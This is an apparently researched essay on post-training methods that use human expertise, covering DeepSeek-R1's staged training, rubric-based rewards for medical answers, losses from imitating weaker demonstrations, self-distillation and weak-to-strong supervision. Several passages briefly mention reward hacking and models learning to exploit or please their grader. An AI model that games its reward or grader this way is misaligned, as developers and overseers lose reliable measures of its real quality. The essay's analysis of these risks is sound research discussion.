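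R1-Zero still depended on human work. Its base model had been trained on a large amount of mathematics and code, including worked reasoning, and DeepSeek acknowledges that some of the web pages in that data contained answers from OpenAI's models. Many of the maths problems came from exams and competitions, and someone had to work out the correct answers. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check automatically. Experts therefore contributed problems and answer keys, but no demonstrations for the model to imitate.

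The training also left R1-Zero with reasoning that was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. Because the rewards covered only checkable problems, the model remained weak at writing and answering general questions. On IF-Eval, a test of following explicit instructions, it scored 46.6%.

### Why DeepSeek-R1 brought examples back

DeepSeek began training the successor model, DeepSeek-R1, with a few thousand examples. The company describes its motive as "primarily product-driven", because users like reasoning that reads like a person thinking aloud in one language.

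The examples came mostly from R1-Zero. DeepSeek had it answer each of thousands of prompts several times and kept the answers that were correct and readable. Annotators then edited some of the model's solutions to make the reasoning sound more natural. A language model used the edited versions as a pattern for rewriting more, and people checked the results.

DeepSeek fine-tuned a new copy of the base model on these examples and then continued in stages. The scores are percentages. AlpacaEval 2.0 compares answers to general requests, and GPQA Diamond consists of difficult science questions.

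| Stage | AIME 2024 | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval 2.0 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 | 75.8 |
| Base model after the first examples | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 | 66.1 |
| After reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 | 70.7 |
| After fine-tuning on 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 | 71.2 |
| Final R1 | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 | 71.5 |

This copy started from the base model, whose accuracy was only 15.6% at the beginning of R1-Zero's training, and reached 59.0%, so imitating a few thousand good solutions taught it a great deal. It still scored below R1-Zero's 77.9%, a gap DeepSeek attributes to the small number of examples. The solutions came from a model that solved the problems much better than the learner.

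About 600,000 of the 800,000 examples in the later set were on reasoning. For these, DeepSeek generated answers with an intermediate version of R1 and kept only the correct ones. The other 200,000 covered tasks such as writing and translation, and came partly from an earlier model's fine-tuning data.

DeepSeek also replaced some human judging for general requests by training a reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers that DeepSeek-V3, an earlier chat model, had compared. This reward was less dependable than an answer key. DeepSeek used it only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final stage, because longer training could lead to reward hacking, in which a model's score rises without its answers improving. For tasks without a reliable reward, such as some kinds of writing, DeepSeek continued to use supervised data from human annotators.

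### Turning an expert's criteria into a reward

Most medical questions have no single answer that a program can check, so Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used rubrics in *Rubrics as Rewards*. The model writes 16 answers to a question, a grader model scores each one against the rubric, and the score becomes the reward. Their training method, like DeepSeek's, compares each answer with the others to the same question.

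In the simplest version, the reward is the weighted share of criteria that an answer meets. This is similar to a HealthBench score, except that an answer gains points for avoiding a likely mistake instead of losing points for making it.

One of their questions is how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents. The reference answer recommends only about 150, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. The table applies the study's weights to two invented answers. One recommends the full 780, and the other recommends 150 and explains why but shows no calculation.

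| Criterion | Weight | Full dose | Partial dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Recommends about 150 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Shows the calculation, then adjusts the dose | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Interprets the blood results as severe | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Does not overlook the risk of correcting too fast | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
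| Reward (share of 5.3) | | 0.32 | 0.49 |

The safer answer scores higher, but an answer that recommends five times the right dose still gets a third of the available reward. If the model's 16 answers averaged less than 0.32, training would make the model more likely to recommend the excessive dose. Gunjal and colleagues got better results overall by showing the grader the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10. This at least allows the grader to give a low rating to an answer with one dangerous fault.

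They also compared this method with fine-tuning on experts' answers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested it on 1,000 others:

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Reward from a grader with no guidance | 23.9% |
| Reward from a grader that sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Reward from model-written rubrics, without reference answers | 32.0% |
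| Reward from physicians' rubrics | 34.8% |
| Reward from model-written rubrics based on reference answers | 35.9% |

Training a model with physicians' rubrics produced a HealthBench score 14.4 points higher than training it to imitate experts' answers. But HealthBench also uses physicians' rubrics to mark answers, which favours training with rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues give no details of the fine-tuning on experts' answers, so a better-tuned version might have scored higher. If the experts' answers were brief, imitating them would also have taught the model to leave out content that earns points. A blind comparison by physicians would have been a fairer test.

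The poor result for imitation does not mean that the experts wrote worse answers than Qwen2.5-7B. Showing the grader a reference answer raised the score from 23.9% to 31.7%, and basing the model-written rubrics on reference answers added almost four points. A model may therefore learn more from an expert's answer when it is used to set grading criteria than when the model imitates it.

The 1.1-point lead of model-written rubrics over physicians' rubrics is too small to mean much, especially since a similar run with model-written rubrics scored 37.2%. Removing the criteria that described likely mistakes did not change that score. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that models are poor at predicting which mistakes will matter, and that this often takes human intuition and expertise. They did not test whether penalties written by physicians would have worked better.

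### Models start writing the criteria

Rubrics have spread to subjects that have answer keys. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes rubrics that penalise faulty steps in a mathematical argument even when the final answer is correct. But it mainly covers work that no program can check, where developers have fewer alternatives to rubrics.

A small experiment in *Autorubric* (2026) gives an idea of the costs. It used 402 prompts and about 3,000 expert-curated criteria, an average of 7.4 per prompt. The grader cost about $12 for five passes through the training prompts, not counting the experts' time. On 81 prompts kept for testing, the number of answers that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30, while the average answer became a third shorter. The gain is modest for such a small test, and the average score on the training prompts rose from 0.774 to 0.825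 before declining in the last two rounds.

*Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the cost of writing medical rubrics by hand prohibitive and proposes that models learn to write them. *Rubricon* (2026) also uses a model to write the rubrics. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on 1,204 HealthBench prompts and tested it on 500 others, using physicians' rubrics only for the test. Qwen3.5-9B did better with Rubricon's rubrics than with those of a rival automatic method at every point they measured.

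This moves further away from training on experts' writing, since the physicians' criteria were now used only to check the result. But the experiment did not include a model trained on the physicians' rubrics, so it does not show that Rubricon's are as good. The same model also graded the answers in both training and the test, so the trained model may have learned to write answers that this grader scores highly, as well as to give better medical answers.

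*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) argues, to the contrary, that expert-written rubrics substantially improve models with modest amounts of data, and that even the best models still have plenty of room to improve. Its leaderboard is on the website of Surge AI, which sells human-made training data and would benefit if developers agreed.

The strongest model on the leaderboard passes only 40.4% of the tasks, but it may still meet most of the experts' criteria, because passing a task requires meeting every one. On a task with 20 criteria, a model that meets each one 95.6% of the time, independently of the others, will pass about 40% of the time. Criteria that a model usually meets can still be worth training on.

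### What developers now pay experts to produce

Developers' papers describe people writing answers for InstructGPT and Llama 2, setting mathematics problems for Llama 3, and correcting model output for Llama 3's tool use and DeepSeek-R1's first training examples. The documentation is weakest on whether leading developers buy grading criteria, or rubrics, for training. The experiments with rubrics used small models, and two of the most favourable accounts have links to companies that sell data. Gunjal and colleagues worked at Scale AI, although their finding that models can write effective rubrics from reference answers does not obviously help a company sell human-written ones.

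OpenAI has published more about experts' work on its tests. For example, physicians wrote criteria for HealthBench Professional, and professionals supplied tasks and finished files for GDPval. OpenAI therefore still pays for complete answers, but in these tests it uses them as a standard for comparing models.

Experts can do the same work for a test as for a training set, because a rubric written to grade answers can also be used to set rewards in training. But none of these papers reports how OpenAI, Anthropic or Google divides its spending on training data among answers, tasks, criteria and corrections, or establishes whether any of the three still buys demonstrations for its strongest models.

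### Cost and quality

The timing of the change is evidence against the explanation that experts could no longer improve on models. Meta moved effort away from written answers in 2023, while developing a model that solved 56.8% of a set of school maths problems, compared with 92.0% for GPT-4. Physicians could still improve the answers of models released in September 2024, more than a year later. Meta had good reasons to prefer having annotators compare answers, even though better writers were available.

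DeepSeek argues that examples written by people limit both how far training can scale and how well a model can perform. R1-Zero shows that a model can learn to solve hard maths problems without such examples. But none of the published versions of R1 was trained on solutions that expert mathematicians had written out in full, with all their checks and false starts. The results therefore do not show whether the limit comes from the experts' ability or from how they usually write up their solutions.

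Paying an expert to write grading criteria can be more cost-effective than paying for an answer, even when the expert's answer would be better than the model's. An expert's answer gives the model one text to imitate. With a rubric for the same question, the developer can pay the expert once and grade 16 answers today and 16 better ones next week. This advantage shrinks if the model learns to exploit the grader or soon meets every criterion, because the developer then needs an expert again to write harder criteria.

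## What a model can learn from demonstrations that are worse than its own answers

If experts' answers are now worse on average than a model's, training the model to imitate all of them should make it worse, and researchers have measured such losses. But an expert may still write a better answer than the model to some questions, and developers can use expert answers without training the model to copy them.

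### Losses from imitating weaker answers

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, measured how much worse Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got when trained to imitate weaker answers. They took a public collection of AI models' answers and removed those from models about as good as the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or better. Fine-tuning on the remaining answers lowered the 8B model's average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, and its score on the general requests in AlpacaEval 2 from 24.9 to 8.9.

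They also fine-tuned the model on its own answers to 50,000 prompts, and its average fell by 1.2 points to 62.7. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different prompts, but fine-tuning on weaker models' answers lowered the average much more, by 7.8 points.

In a simpler experiment, Geng and colleagues used the number of bold headings in an answer as the measure of its quality. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally wrote 5.9 headings per answer. It wrote 4.4 after imitating answers with three headings and 2.9 after imitating answers with two. After imitating answers with nine headings, it wrote 24.6, so a model can also overshoot its demonstrations.

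### Good demonstrations that also lower scores

A model can get worse after training on good answers too. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) trained copies of one model on different teachers' answers to the same prompts. The strongest teacher, Kimi K3, scored 27.0 on the test, but its student scored 19.7, the lowest of all the students. The best student, trained on a mid-ranked teacher's answers, scored 22.8. Kimi K3's student seems to have learned to reason at the same length as its teacher, but without its teacher's ability.

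One explanation is that text from another source is unlike anything the student would write, so learning to produce it disrupts abilities the student already has. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tested this by training a small student model, Qwen3.5-4B, to express concern for animal welfare. They began with answers by GPT-4.1 and had either GPT-4.1 or the student rewrite them. The student lost less accuracy on GPQA's science questions when it trained on its own rewrites than when it trained on GPT-4.1's. Rewrites by Sonnet 5, a stronger model from Anthropic, also lowered its accuracy, but rewrites by Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model from the student's family, did about as little harm as the student's own. The harm therefore depended more on how unfamiliar the text was to the student than on how capable its writer was.

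Human experts' text may be even less familiar to a model. In *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025) asked former competition mathematicians to write detailed solutions to 50 problems. After fine-tuning on these solutions, the base model Qwen2.5-32B solved 3.9% to 5.5% of the problems in a hard test, depending on which of four versions of the solutions was used. It solved 19.3% when fine-tuned instead on a reasoning model's correct solutions to the same 50 problems, which were similar in length. Like DeepSeek, Du and colleagues point to the exploration that written solutions leave out, since people usually write them after they have finished exploring.

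Training on short answers can harm a model just because the answers are short. In *InstructReplay* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models on factual answers of about 30 tokens, while the models' usual answers to general instructions were about 340 tokens long. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems, the share of answers that the grading program could not read rose from 6% to 45%. The models had stopped using the expected format, and the researchers suspect that the training damaged the models' knowledge far less.

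Fine-tuning doesn't always cause these losses. In *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), gentle fine-tuning raised a model's score on school maths problems from 44.8% to 51.2% and did almost no harm elsewhere, while aggressive fine-tuning lowered the maths score to 42.0%. Training a model on its own text isn't always safer. *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* (2025) reports that Mistral-7B averaged 32.7 after training on an original set of solutions and 28.4 after training on solutions by an already fine-tuned copy of itself.

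A drop in a model's scores after training on experts' answers is therefore weak evidence that the experts wrote worse answers than the model did. Researchers would have to compare the answers directly to establish that.

### Keeping only the answers that beat the model

Suppose a model's answers average 60 points with a standard deviation of 15, and an expert's average 50 with a standard deviation of 20. Assume that both sets of scores follow bell curves and are independent. The expert's score minus the model's then has a mean of −10 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{15^2 + 20^2} = 25$. The expert does better on about 34% of the questions, because the difference must be above zero, which is 0.4 standard deviations above its mean.

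A developer who could always identify the better answer would keep the expert's for those questions and the model's for the rest. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution and $\varphi$ for its density, the average score of the answers kept is

$$60\,\Phi(0.4) + 50\,\Phi(-0.4) + 25\,\varphi(0.4) \approx 65.8$$

Training on all of the expert's answers would move the model from 60 towards 50, while training on this selection would move it towards 66. The improvement comes entirely from the 34% of questions on which the expert does better, where the expert averages 67 and the model 50.

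Independence is a generous assumption, because a hard question is usually hard for everyone. If the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.5, the expert would do better on 29% of the questions, and the best selection would average 63.3.

The developer also has to find the better answers, which is difficult when they are rare. In GDPval, GPT-5.5 matched or beat the professional in 84.9% of comparisons, so the professional's file was better in about 15 cases out of 100. Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time, close to the accuracy estimated earlier for GDPval's judges. The judge would select 12 of the 15 better human files, but also 17 of the other 85. Only 12 of the 29 selected files would be better than the model's, so a developer who trained on all 29 would mostly be teaching the model to do worse.

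To make even half of the selected files better than the model's, the judge would have to be right 85% of the time. For nine-tenths of them, the judge would have to be right 98% of the time. A developer could instead ask several judges and keep a file only if all of them prefer it. If each is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the results for 100 tasks are:

| Judges who must agree | Human files selected | Of these, really better |
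|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.0 | 12.0 (41%) |
| 2 | 13.0 | 9.6 (74%) |
| 3 | 8.4 | 7.7 (92%) |

With three judges, the selection contains fairly few errors, but the developer has paid for 100 human files and at least 100 verdicts to get about eight useful demonstrations. If the judges share a weakness, such as favoring attractive layouts, their agreement is weaker evidence of quality.

This count treats all mistakes as equally bad, although judges are more likely to confuse two answers of similar quality, where choosing the worse one makes little difference. To allow for this in the example with bell curves, suppose the judge's estimate of each difference in quality has a random error with a standard deviation of 25 points. The selected answers then average 62.9, so half of the gain remains. If the standard deviation is 50 points, the average is 60.1 and almost none of the gain remains.

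When questions have known answers, a developer can estimate without a human judge where demonstrations will help. *RASFT* (2026) has the model attempt each problem first, then gives an expert's solution more weight in training if the model struggles and less if it already solves the problem reliably.

### Learning from a solution without copying it

Even well-chosen demonstrations can make a model worse if their text is unfamiliar to it. Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on human-written solutions to 417 competition problems that it had failed to solve in 32 attempts. The solutions were better than anything the model had produced, but fine-tuning on them still left it worse than before.

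The researchers blame the steps that the human solutions skip. A reader can fill in "solving with the quadratic formula, we obtain", but a model that copies such jumps learns to skip work it needs to do. They therefore gave the model each human solution as a reference and had it write out the full reasoning in its own words, which made the solutions about four times as long on average. Even then, the model sometimes forced its reasoning towards a result it had already seen. To discourage this, they trained it away from the text it tended to write when shown only the intermediate results.

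The table gives the model's scores on three new sets of problems. A problem counts as solved in 128 attempts if at least one of them is correct.

| Test | One attempt, before | One attempt, after | 128 attempts, before | 128 attempts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO-AnswerBench | 6.8% | 6.4% | 33.5% | 37.8% |
| BeyondAIME | 4.1% | 4.3% | 41.0% | 46.0% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 9.8% | 8.8% | 51.7% | 63.3% |

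After training, the model could solve more problems if given enough attempts, but its first attempts were no more reliable. The human reasoning mattered, because the model got worse when it received only the final answers and trained on its own explanations of them. The method also made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct worse, and it left Qwen2.5-7B's total score on the hard HealthBench conversations unchanged at 0.16.

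*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) keeps even closer to the model's own writing. Its method uses the same model as both student and teacher. The student answers a question without help. The teacher also receives an expert's demonstration, and gives a probability for each token the student might write next. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, but only on text the student has written.

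They tried this with medical demonstrations that gave answers without any reasoning. Olmo-3-7B-Think, a small reasoning model, started at 31.2% accuracy. Ordinary fine-tuning on the demonstrations reduced this to 23.5% and shortened the model's answers by almost a third. The new method raised accuracy to 43.7% using the same demonstrations. It takes about four times as long to train, and it works poorly with very small models, which cannot make good use of an example in their prompt. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) tested this kind of training over a series of tasks and calls the signal "powerful yet fragile".

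A human solution can also help a model find its own mistake. For *InT* (2026), researchers had Qwen3-4B-Instruct compare its failed attempt at a problem with a reference solution, identify its first wrong step and write a replacement. The model then continued from there. They tested this on 334 problems that it had failed to solve in 128 attempts, and gave it 32 more attempts in each condition:

| Starting point for the new attempts | Problems solved at least once |
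|---|---|
| The problem alone | 40 |
| The attempt up to and including the wrong step | 29 |
| A corrected step, written without the reference solution | 47 |
| A corrected step, written with the reference solution | 80 |

The researchers then fine-tuned the model on its own text up to and including the corrected step. Such a demonstration is mostly text the model had already written, as was the physician's revision of the warfarin answer.

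### Averaging out experts' errors

A model can outperform all the demonstrators it learns from if they make different mistakes. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed this with chess. They trained small models to predict the next move in game records from the website Lichess. One model trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The models never received the rules of chess or the players' ratings.

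Imitation alone gives a model its demonstrators' average result, so it can't beat the best of them. But a developer can also make the model favour its most probable choice by lowering a setting called the temperature. At temperature $\tau$, a choice with probability $p_i$ gets the new probability

$$\frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

Suppose that in some position half the players find the best move, 30% make one mistake and 20% make another. At a temperature of 1, the model plays the best move half the time. At 0.5 it does so 66% of the time, and at 0.1 more than 99% of the time. Lowering the temperature has much the same effect as taking a majority vote among the players.

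At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about a 1500 level. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't play better than those players. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in the stronger players' moves and think this is the reason. A player rated 1000 may play like a 1500 player who blunders at random, and a vote removes random blunders, but it can't remove a mistake that most players make. If half of the players in the example made the same mistake and only 30% found the best move, a low temperature would make the model choose the mistake more than 99% of the time.

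The same reasoning applies to experts with different specialties. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model can outperform all of its demonstrators if each is right within one area and guesses at random outside it. A model trained on answers from a cardiologist and a dermatologist could therefore beat either of them across both fields. But real experts do not guess at random outside their field, and several may remember the same outdated advice.

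The chess models started with no knowledge of the game, so everything their demonstrators collectively knew was new to them. A frontier model that already answers better than each individual expert would gain only if the experts' combined answer were better than its own. A developer would also need several experts to answer the same or very similar questions, which multiplies the cost. Zhang and colleagues stress that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

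### Generalising beyond a weaker supervisor

A model may also outperform its supervisor because it already knows more. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this with pairs of AI models, using the weaker one as a stand-in for a human who supervises a more capable system. They fine-tuned a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then fine-tuned a large model on those labels. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the large model on correct answers to find the best performance it could reach. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) sets out their measure of success, the performance gap recovered:

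$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong} - \text{weak}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

If the supervisor scores 60, the large model scores 72 after learning from its labels, and the ceiling is 80, the large model has recovered 12 of the 20 points, a PGR of 0.6. A PGR of 0 would mean it did no better than its supervisor.

The large model can exceed 60 because it learned a great deal in its first stage of training, and the labels mainly specify which task to apply that knowledge to. It is less likely to learn the supervisor's mistakes if they follow no pattern. But with enough training it can learn to imitate even these, so Burns and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewards the large model for confidence in its own predictions. This improved results on most of their language datasets.

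Later work has found limits to the method. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) used an image classifier as the supervisor and stopped its training at different points. The student recovered much of the gap when the supervisor was close to the student's ceiling, but a steadily smaller share as the supervisor got weaker. A theoretical paper, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), concludes that the supervisor has to be good and that the student should not train on the supervisor's labels for too long.

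A high PGR does not guarantee that a frontier model would gain from experts' demonstrations, because PGR does not include the model's score before training. If the large model in the example had already scored 75 with a good prompt, learning from the supervisor would have lowered its score by three points, but the PGR would still be 0.6. The method helps most when a model has knowledge that it does not yet apply to the task.

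Geng and colleagues got more out of weak answers by using them in pairs. With direct preference optimisation, a form of training on comparisons, a model learns to favour the better answer $y^+$ over the worse answer $y^-$. If $\pi_0$ is the model before training, $\sigma$ the logistic function and $\beta$ a constant, the loss for each pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

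The loss depends on how far training has shifted the model towards one answer relative to the other, so the better answer doesn't have to be as good as the model's own. Imitating the weak answers reduced Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average from 63.9 to 56.1. When Geng and colleagues instead trained the model to prefer the same answers to even worse ones, its average rose slightly, from 63.9 to 64.5.

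A model trained on pairs learns which direction is better but not how far to go. In the experiment with bold headings, training the model to prefer three headings to two raised the average number of headings from 5.9 to 81, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. If a developer trained a model to prefer experts' fuller answers to their shorter ones, it might similarly learn to write extremely long answers.

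### Small sets that teach format and norms

Someone who is worse than a model at a task can still show it how the developer wants its answers to look. Under the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, proposed in *LIMA* (2023), a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in its first stage of training, and fine-tuning mainly teaches it which formats to use with users. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for fine-tuning. To test this, the researchers collected 1,000 varied prompts with answers in a consistent style, taking some from question-and-answer forums and writing others by hand. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), they used this set to fine-tune the 65-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA.

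*What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) credits *LIMA* with showing that 1,000 carefully chosen examples can be enough to turn a pretrained model into an assistant, but argues that the ability to reason may be less superficial than style. Du and colleagues' results only partly fit this view. After training on 20 solutions by a reasoning model, Qwen2.5-32B outperformed a much larger mathematical model, 17.1% to 11.7%. But none of their sets of 50 human solutions had that effect, so a small set works only if its examples show the kind of reasoning the model needs.

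Two successors to *LIMA*, s1 and LIMO, each use a thousand worked solutions or fewer, with s1 going over them 5 times and LIMO 15 times. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) compares a model trained on 579 solutions about eight times each with one trained on 4,480 different solutions once each. Both solved about 95% of new problems, but the model trained on repeated solutions lost accuracy when the researchers fine-tuned it again. A developer who saves money by repeating a small set may therefore get a model that is more likely to lose accuracy in later fine-tuning.

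Rules about behaviour can be even easier to demonstrate if the examples include them in writing. De la Fuente and Conmy trained Qwen3-4B on maths solutions with the final answer in a box, and wanted it to box its answers to other questions too. After training on the solutions alone, it did so 10.3% of the time. When each solution began with the sentence "I always put my final answer in \boxed{}", the rate rose to 94.5%. Part of this gain is unexplained, because a sentence with no mention of boxes raised the rate to 62.5%.

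A person can write that sentence without being better than the model at mathematics. Similarly, a hospital's physicians could show a chatbot when to refer a patient to the emergency department, even if their explanations of the illness were worse than its own. But a model that imitates their full answers learns their explanations along with the rule. De la Fuente and Conmy limited such side effects when they trained Qwen3-32B on answers by Claude that followed a written philosophy. They mixed in general questions that Qwen had answered itself, which restored most of its lost accuracy on science questions and kept the new behaviour. Using Sonnet's answers to the same general questions did not restore the accuracy.

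### Questions on which no expert does better

In the example with bell curves, the model's answer is better than the expert's on 66% of the questions. On these questions, the model cannot improve by imitating either the expert's answer or its own. Other experts may have better answers to some of them, but where none can improve on the model's answer, even a perfect selection of the experts' answers does not help the model improve.

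The model may still do better on another attempt. If two attempts at the same question each average 60 points with a standard deviation of 15, and their scores have a correlation of $\rho$, the better of the two averages

$$60 + 15\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{\pi}}$$

The better of two independent attempts by the model would average 68.5, compared with 65.8 for the better of the model's answer and the expert's. But a model tends to repeat its mistakes. If its attempts have a correlation of 0.8, the better one averages 63.8, so adding the expert's answer helps more because the expert knows different things. This is true whenever the correlation is above about 0.54.

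A judge who chooses between the model's attempts has to recognise differences in quality that no expert could produce by writing an answer. These differences will often be small, with a standard deviation of only 9.5 points in the example with a correlation of 0.8. The judge with a random error of 25 points, who preserved half of the gain from experts' answers, would preserve about a third of the gain here, or 1.3 points out of 3.8. Judges therefore need to be more precise as the differences between good answers shrink.

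The judge also has to choose the better answer for the right reasons. If two answers sound convincing but one relies on an outdated guideline, a judge who rewards fluency will train the model for fluency rather than accuracy. A medical judge may need time to check sources, or a colleague's second opinion.

Even a perfect judge cannot help much if all of the model's attempts fail. Mendes and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning on their 417 hard problems, rewarding correct final answers. The share of BeyondAIME problems that the model solved in 128 attempts fell slightly, from 41.0% to 40.0%, whereas their method based on human solutions raised it to 46.0%. If no expert can solve a problem either, there is no human solution to learn from, and a judge who marks only the final answer gives every failed attempt the same score. To teach the model anything, the judge would have to recognise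 which failed attempt came closer, for example by spotting a correct step that the others lack.
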